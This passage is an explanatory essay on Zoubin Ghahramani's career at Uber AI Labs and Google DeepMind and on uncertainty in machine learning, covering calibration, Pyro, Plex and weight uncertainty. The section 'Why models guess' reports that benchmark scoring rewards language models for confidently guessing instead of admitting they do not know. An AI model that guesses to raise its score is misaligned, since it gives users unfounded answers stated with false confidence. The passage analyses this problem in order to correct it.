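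The case for reporting confidence is strongest in driving, where one mistake can be far worse than another. Suppose a car's camera picks up something that is almost certainly a plastic bag but could be a child, and hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a child is above about 1 in 10,000. If the vision system reported only the most likely object, a bag, the car would not brake.

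This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the system puts the chance of a child at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the car will also drive on. The article suggests a calibration stage in which the machine tests its own certainty, but such a test relies on past data and is of little use for conditions missing from them. Adrian Weller, who worked with Ghahramani and led the project on trust, wanted systems to detect when their surroundings had changed and give a warning or switch to a safer mode. On a foggy night in heavy traffic, for example, a car might hand over to a human driver. Brown's accident suggests that this could be difficult, because the system would have to detect its own uncertainty and the driver would have to be paying attention.

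Ghahramani also wanted machine learning systems to explain their decisions. He said that users don't really know what is going on inside these systems, and that trust would be "less of an issue" if the processes behind their decisions were more transparent. His example was the Automatic Statistician, which produces written reports. If an explanation shows that a diagnosis depends on a mark left by the scanner, a doctor can reject the diagnosis even when the system gives it a high probability. A passenger in a moving car has no time to read an explanation, but investigators would want one after a crash.

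Transparency would not always increase trust, since it would sometimes expose a good reason not to trust a system. Exposing such reasons seems a better argument for transparency than the one Ghahramani gave. The article also raises the question of whether a driverless car should hit pedestrians or risk the lives of its occupants. Neither calibration nor explanation can settle that question, because it is about how much weight to give each person's safety.

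### Uber AI Labs

Uber bought Geometric Intelligence partly because of driverless cars, which it had begun experimenting with in Pittsburgh in September 2016. It announced the purchase on 5 December, at an undisclosed price. The startup's 15 staff became the core of Uber AI Labs, a new research division in San Francisco. Holden (2016) wrote in the announcement, *Founding Uber AI Labs*, that Marcus would direct it. A news report excerpted in NYU's *Uber Bets on Artificial Intelligence With Acquisition and New Lab* names Marcus and Ghahramani as co-directors. Marcus was probably the senior of the two, since later reports call him the head of the labs.

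He left after three months. On 8 March 2017 he announced that he was returning to his family in New York and would become a special adviser to Uber on AI, as CIOL reported. Uber named Ghahramani chief scientist on 14 March, according to its own news index and Marinova (2017), in *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role*. Some summaries of his career date the appointment to 2016, probably because he joined Uber that December. The post was new, according to Axios (2017), and he moved to San Francisco to take it up. He oversaw the labs and led machine learning strategy across the company, and later he was also vice president for AI.

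Uber's announcement included his reasons for accepting. The company's problems came from the physical world, which is "complex and difficult to predict", and he thought his probabilistic methods would clearly be useful there. He also liked that Uber had plenty of data and computing power. This was compatible with Geometric Intelligence's aim of learning from little data, for the reason he had given in *Nature* about hospital patients. A company with records of more than five billion rides may still have only a few for any one rider or kind of accident.

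The labs' research ranged well beyond his own field. In November 2017 he welcomed the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, a former director of the Gatsby Unit and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards (Ghahramani (2017), in *Welcoming Peter Dayan to Uber AI Labs*). Jeff Clune and others at the labs developed POET, an algorithm that invents its own challenges and learns to solve them. The work won a best paper award at a conference in 2019 (Vorwerck (2019), in *Advancing AI*). Uber also released Ludwig, a toolbox for training deep learning models without writing code, and used it to help predict food delivery times.

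The project closest to Ghahramani's own research was Pyro, a probabilistic programming language that the labs released as open-source software in November 2017. The user writes a model as an ordinary Python program in which some values are random draws, so the program describes how the data might have arisen. The user then writes a second program, called a guide, which proposes values for the latent variables, and Pyro uses variational inference to fit the guide to the posterior.

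Ghahramani headed the labs but was not an author of the *Pyro* paper. In it, Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) cited his *Nature* review for the promise of probabilistic models and complained that researchers still wrote most such models from scratch. That year he co-wrote a paper with Hong Ge and Kai Xu on Turing, a different probabilistic language.

Bingham and colleagues tested whether Pyro's convenience made it slow by training the same model in Pyro and directly in PyTorch, the deep learning library on which Pyro runs. With small networks, one update took 6.8 milliseconds in Pyro and 3.8 in PyTorch, or 78% longer in Pyro. With five times as many units in each hidden layer, the times were 10.1 and 7.7 milliseconds, or about a third longer. The slowdown therefore matters less for larger models, which take longest to train.

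Their other test used Bach's chorales, which Ghahramani and Jordan had also used in the 1990s. They rebuilt a published model of musical sequences and got a lower bound on the log likelihood of −6.87, compared with −6.93 in the original. Replacing the guide with a more flexible one took a few lines of code and raised the bound to −6.80. This gain is small, and it matters less to a researcher than being able to change the approximation easily, without working out new update formulas.

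Uber contributed Pyro to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, in February 2019. By then, Pyro's users included Siemens, IBM and several universities. Uber used it for forecasting, planning advertising campaigns and combining data from different sensors, according to the Linux Foundation's *Pyro Probabilistic Programming Language Becomes Newest LF Deep Learning Project* (2019).

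None of these projects tested Marcus's 2015 claim about learning from less data, though the question was still relevant to Uber. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told Baker that the labs' work looked exciting, but that its methods needed a great deal of data and so gave Uber a reason to collect as much as possible about its customers. Sharkey also pointed to concern that learning algorithms could discriminate by gender and ethnicity, and said the field urgently needed regulation. A method that learned from a few examples would have eased the worry about data collection, but not the one about discrimination.

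Uber closed the labs in May 2020. It had lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and in April 2020 the pandemic cut its ride business by 80%. On 18 May the company announced 3,000 redundancies on top of 3,700 earlier that month, a quarter of its workforce in total (Abril, 2020, *Uber's new plan*). Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told staff that the labs were closing because of "necessary cost cuts" and a greater focus on the core business. The closure was thus part of a general retreat from long-term bets, so it is poor evidence about the quality of the research. Clune had already left for the AI company OpenAI, and Stanley followed in June. Ghahramani announced his departure on 1 September and joined Google later that month.

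## Google, 2020 to 2026: leading Google Brain, then Google DeepMind

Ghahramani joined Google in September 2020 as a senior research director in Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group. He became a vice president and head of the group in 2021. That year the Royal Society also gave him its Milner Award, for outstanding achievements in computer science in Europe. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, where he is now a vice president of research. A Google profile still lists him as the leader of Brain. He has kept his Cambridge chair.

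His exact duties are not public. His University of Cambridge biography and a 2025 speaker page from MIT Technology Review give his title but name no team. In January 2026 he posted about "our robotics team" and Google DeepMind's partnership with the robot maker Boston Dynamics. This suggests that his responsibilities include robotics, though an executive might use "our" for any team in the company. He does not appear to run Gemini, Google's main family of models. In its podcast notes, Google DeepMind (2026) describes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as leading that work.

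On 10 May 2023, three weeks after Google announced the merger, Ghahramani introduced PaLM 2, a predecessor of Gemini, in a blog post. PaLM 2 was a large language model trained on text in more than 100 languages. It came in four sizes, the smallest able to run on a phone, and Google was already using it in more than 25 products. According to Google's technical report, the largest version was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but took more computation to train. Ghahramani had set word prediction aside in his *Nature* review, and his own research had offered an alternative to the approach whose success he was now announcing.

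Later that month the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ghahramani's former supervisor Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Ghahramani is not among the first 50 signatories, but the list has several hundred names, so he may still have signed.

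### The Future of Compute Review

Ghahramani also led an independent review for the UK government of the computing power British researchers would need. The review, published in March 2023, found that the country had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity and none of the 25 fastest machines. It recommended building an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations per second, and providing researchers with at least 3,000 of the most advanced AI chips.

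The government promised £900 million for both in that month's budget. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, well above the number the review recommended for AI. A new government cancelled £800 million of funding for the exascale machine in August 2024, then in June 2025 committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, the site chosen for the original project.

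### From error bars to reliability

Ghahramani's research at Google began with an attempt to make two older lines of his work more practical. Deep Gaussian processes, the stacked models he and Yarin Gal had used to justify dropout, provide error bars but are hard to train. In *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021), he and five co-authors wrote that these models had "struggled for relevance in applications" because Bayesian inference in them was difficult and computationally demanding.

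They therefore chose a variational approximation whose average prediction has exactly the form of a standard neural network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. An engineer can train that network in the usual way and then use it as the starting point for the deep Gaussian process, which adds the variance. The method was more accurate and faster to train than existing methods for deep Gaussian processes. Because that comparison covers only a small field, it gives someone who already has a working neural network little reason to switch.

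*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which Ghahramani co-wrote, approached the problem from the other side. The team began with large pretrained models, which had performed extraordinarily well but also failed in puzzling ways, and extended them. They called a model reliable if it predicts well and does so consistently across many decision-making tasks. These fall under three headings:

- uncertainty, which includes passing doubtful cases to a person (selective prediction) and noticing that an input belongs to no class seen in training (open set recognition);
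- robust generalisation, which means staying accurate, with sensible probabilities, on data unlike the training data;
- adaptation, which includes learning from a few examples and choosing which examples to have labelled.

Selective prediction shows why accuracy is an incomplete measure. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 diagnoses, and the 20 cases in which it is least confident are sent to a doctor. If those cases include 15 of the mistakes, only five remain in the other 80 diagnoses, and accuracy on them is about 94%, up from 80% overall. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the referred cases will include about four mistakes, and accuracy on the rest will stay at about 80%.

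Tran and colleagues devised 11 types of task over 36 datasets and built two extended models, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for language. They reported that Plex greatly improved on the state of the art across the tasks and removed the need to design and tune a separate model for each. The same team assembled the tests and the models, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the improvement. The broad definition of reliability is the more durable contribution, since a method can do well on one part of it and badly on another.

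They also found that results depended on the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data, which went up to 4 billion examples. This makes it hard to attribute the reliability to the treatment of uncertainty alone. A larger model may be more reliable simply because it has learned more about the world and meets fewer unfamiliar inputs.

### Confidence and correctness in language models

On 26 August 2026, Google DeepMind released a podcast episode on Ghahramani's subject, *The mathematics of AI uncertainty*. It lasts just under 45 minutes. The two longest parts, about ten minutes each, cover Bayesian thinking in AI and uncertainty in the real world. A two-minute part covers the difference between correctness and confidence, and the last eight minutes cover future research and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

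In its description of the episode, Google DeepMind writes that AI usually answers "with unwavering authority" even when it is wrong, and that it lacks "self-doubt". The company asks whether better machine uncertainty could be one of the missing pieces in improving AI. This is the company's wording, not Ghahramani's.

The description is too sweeping for present systems, since a language model can produce a statement of doubt and even a good reason for it. In November 2025 Plus Magazine, which covers mathematics for general readers, asked ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it answered "Paris" with complete certainty. For Equatorial Guinea it answered Malabo with 99% confidence, and explained the missing 1% by the country's plan to move its capital to Ciudad de la Paz.

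Checking whether the 99% means anything is harder. The model generated that figure as text, and one correct answer cannot test it. A hundred answers with a stated confidence of 99% should include about one mistake. If the model is right only 95% of the time, the expected number is five, and there is less than a 4% chance of seeing one or none. This test is easy to run with questions about capital cities, but much harder for a doctor who wants a second opinion about a rare disease, because there may not be a hundred comparable cases with known answers.

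Calibration alone is also not enough. A model that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers call the missing ability discrimination. *Estimating and Calibrating Uncertainty in LLMs* (Ivanova, 2025) described trade-offs between calibration, discrimination and how much computation a method needs.

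She also examined how calibration depends on temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two possible words have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the first rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 60% at a temperature of 2. The model's weights and the evidence are the same in all three cases, so at most one of the three figures can be calibrated. Changing the temperature to make the writing livelier therefore also changes the stated uncertainty.

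### Why models guess

Language models do start out with a kind of calibration. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. If a word follows some phrase 70% of the time, a model that gives it probability q pays on average

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log (1 − q)

Using natural logarithms, this is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99. The overconfident prediction therefore gives more than twice the loss at q = 0.7, and training on enough text pushes q towards the true frequency.

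The computer scientist Santosh Vempala argued in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that pretrained models are calibrated but cannot tell fact from fiction. He was presenting a September 2025 paper he wrote with Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. Their clearest example is birthdays. A model cannot work out a birthday from a person's name or work, so it has to memorise the date, which is hard if the date appears only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the paper's analysis implies that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

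A model could still reply "I don't know", and Vempala saw no reason in principle why later training could not reduce the errors to zero. The obstacle is the marking. Current tests give the same score to "I don't know" as to a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is always worth making. He proposed giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a negative score for a mistake. If a mistake costs c points and the model has probability p of being right, answering gains on average

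p − (1 − p) × c

which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). A penalty of 9 thus tells the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets four right, while the other replies "I don't know" to all 40.

| Penalty for a mistake | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
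|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | above 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | above 75% | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | above 90% | −260 | 60 |

Current tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't. Training models to rank higher on these tests will make them guess more, whatever their internal probabilities are.

This supports Ghahramani's view that machines should report when they are unsure. It gives less support to the view that present models lack Bayesian inference. An ideal Bayesian system that had never seen a person's birthday would spread its probability over 365 days, and if forced to name one, it would nearly always be wrong. The remedy for both kinds of system is to stop rewarding guesses. However, Vempala's scheme rewards a model for acting on its confidence but does not give it confidence levels that distinguish true answers from false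 ones. The model that is 70% confident about everything would answer every question at a penalty of 1 and none at a penalty of 3.

### Uncertainty in the weights

A network has uncertainty in its weights as well as in the words it predicts. Training finds one setting of the weights, but many others might have fitted the data equally well and given different answers on other inputs. Dropout was an attempt to measure this spread with little computation. In October 2026 Peter Coveney of University College London and Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, proposed a new method for large networks.

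Highfield (2026) explained in *How Science Works* that the problem had already been serious in much smaller models. Coveney, Edeling and colleagues examined CovidSim, the Imperial College London epidemic simulation that influenced British lockdown policy in 2020. It had 940 parameters, but standard methods for quantifying uncertainty could handle only about ten. Trying just three values of each parameter takes 59,049 runs for ten parameters and would take about 4 × 10²⁸ for 60. Coveney, Edeling and colleagues selected 60 parameters with advice from the Imperial team and found that 19 dominated the predictions. Just three explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the latent period of the infection, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before a suspected case isolated.

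In one scenario, the average death toll over all the runs was almost double the toll from the single run in Imperial's best-known report, and rare outcomes were five or six times higher. Error bars drawn around the single run would therefore have been in the wrong place. An average can differ this much from a single run because epidemics grow by multiplication. If infections might double 8, 10 or 12 times with equal probability, the middle value gives 1,024 infections for each original one, but the average over the three is 1,792.

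Nobody can shorten the list this way for a neural network. An epidemiologist can say which of CovidSim's parameters are likely to matter because each one stands for something, such as how easily the infection spreads, but a single weight among billions has no such meaning. Coveney and Edeling's method estimates how uncertainty in the weights affects some of a trained network's predictions, without having to find the important weights.

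Highfield, who has written with Coveney and has no evident reason to undersell the work, called the advance "narrower but important". The method does not make AI trustworthy in general, and nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's false statements. Any method of this kind would probably miss some of them. If the training text repeats a falsehood thousands of times, every setting of the weights that fits the text will reproduce it, and the spread between their answers will be small.

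### Capability without explicit Bayesian inference

The main objection to Ghahramani's programme is that language models have improved over the past decade without a treatment of uncertainty over their weights. If such a treatment were essential to general capability, these models should have stopped improving by now. The progress from PaLM 2 and its contemporaries to the systems of 2026 came from more data, more computation and better training, and the models still normally run on one setting of their weights. Averaging over ten settings would make each answer cost about ten times as much, and a developer can often do more with that money by training a larger model.

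A subtler version of the objection is that large models learn to make Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule. Imagine training a network to predict coin tosses, where half the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time. It sees three heads in a row from a new coin. By Bayes' rule the probability that the coin is biased is now

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.85

and the probability of a fourth head is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%. This is also how often a fourth head follows three in the training data. The logarithmic penalty therefore drives the network towards 84%, and a network that reaches it has in effect weighed the two hypotheses, though it contains no explicit prior or posterior. Text is full of similar regularities, which may be one reason why scale has worked so well.

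The argument covers uncertainty that the training data can resolve, such as which of two familiar kinds of coin this is. It doesn't guarantee anything about a coin with tails on both sides if training never included one. But an explicit Bayesian whose prior allowed only the two familiar kinds would do no better. After a thousand tails, it would be certain that the coin was fair and still put the chance of another tail at 50%. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, makes the general point that every model contains an assumption about uncertainty, often unstated, and that this assumption determines the answer where data are rare.

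Explicit methods at least make the assumption visible, so people can question it before relying on the result. That seems a good reason to use them where data are scarce and mistakes are serious, but it gives little reason to expect that they are what AGI still lacks. Robotics is probably the best remaining test at Google DeepMind, because robot experience is still expensive to collect, as Ghahramani pointed out when he was at Geometric Intelligence.
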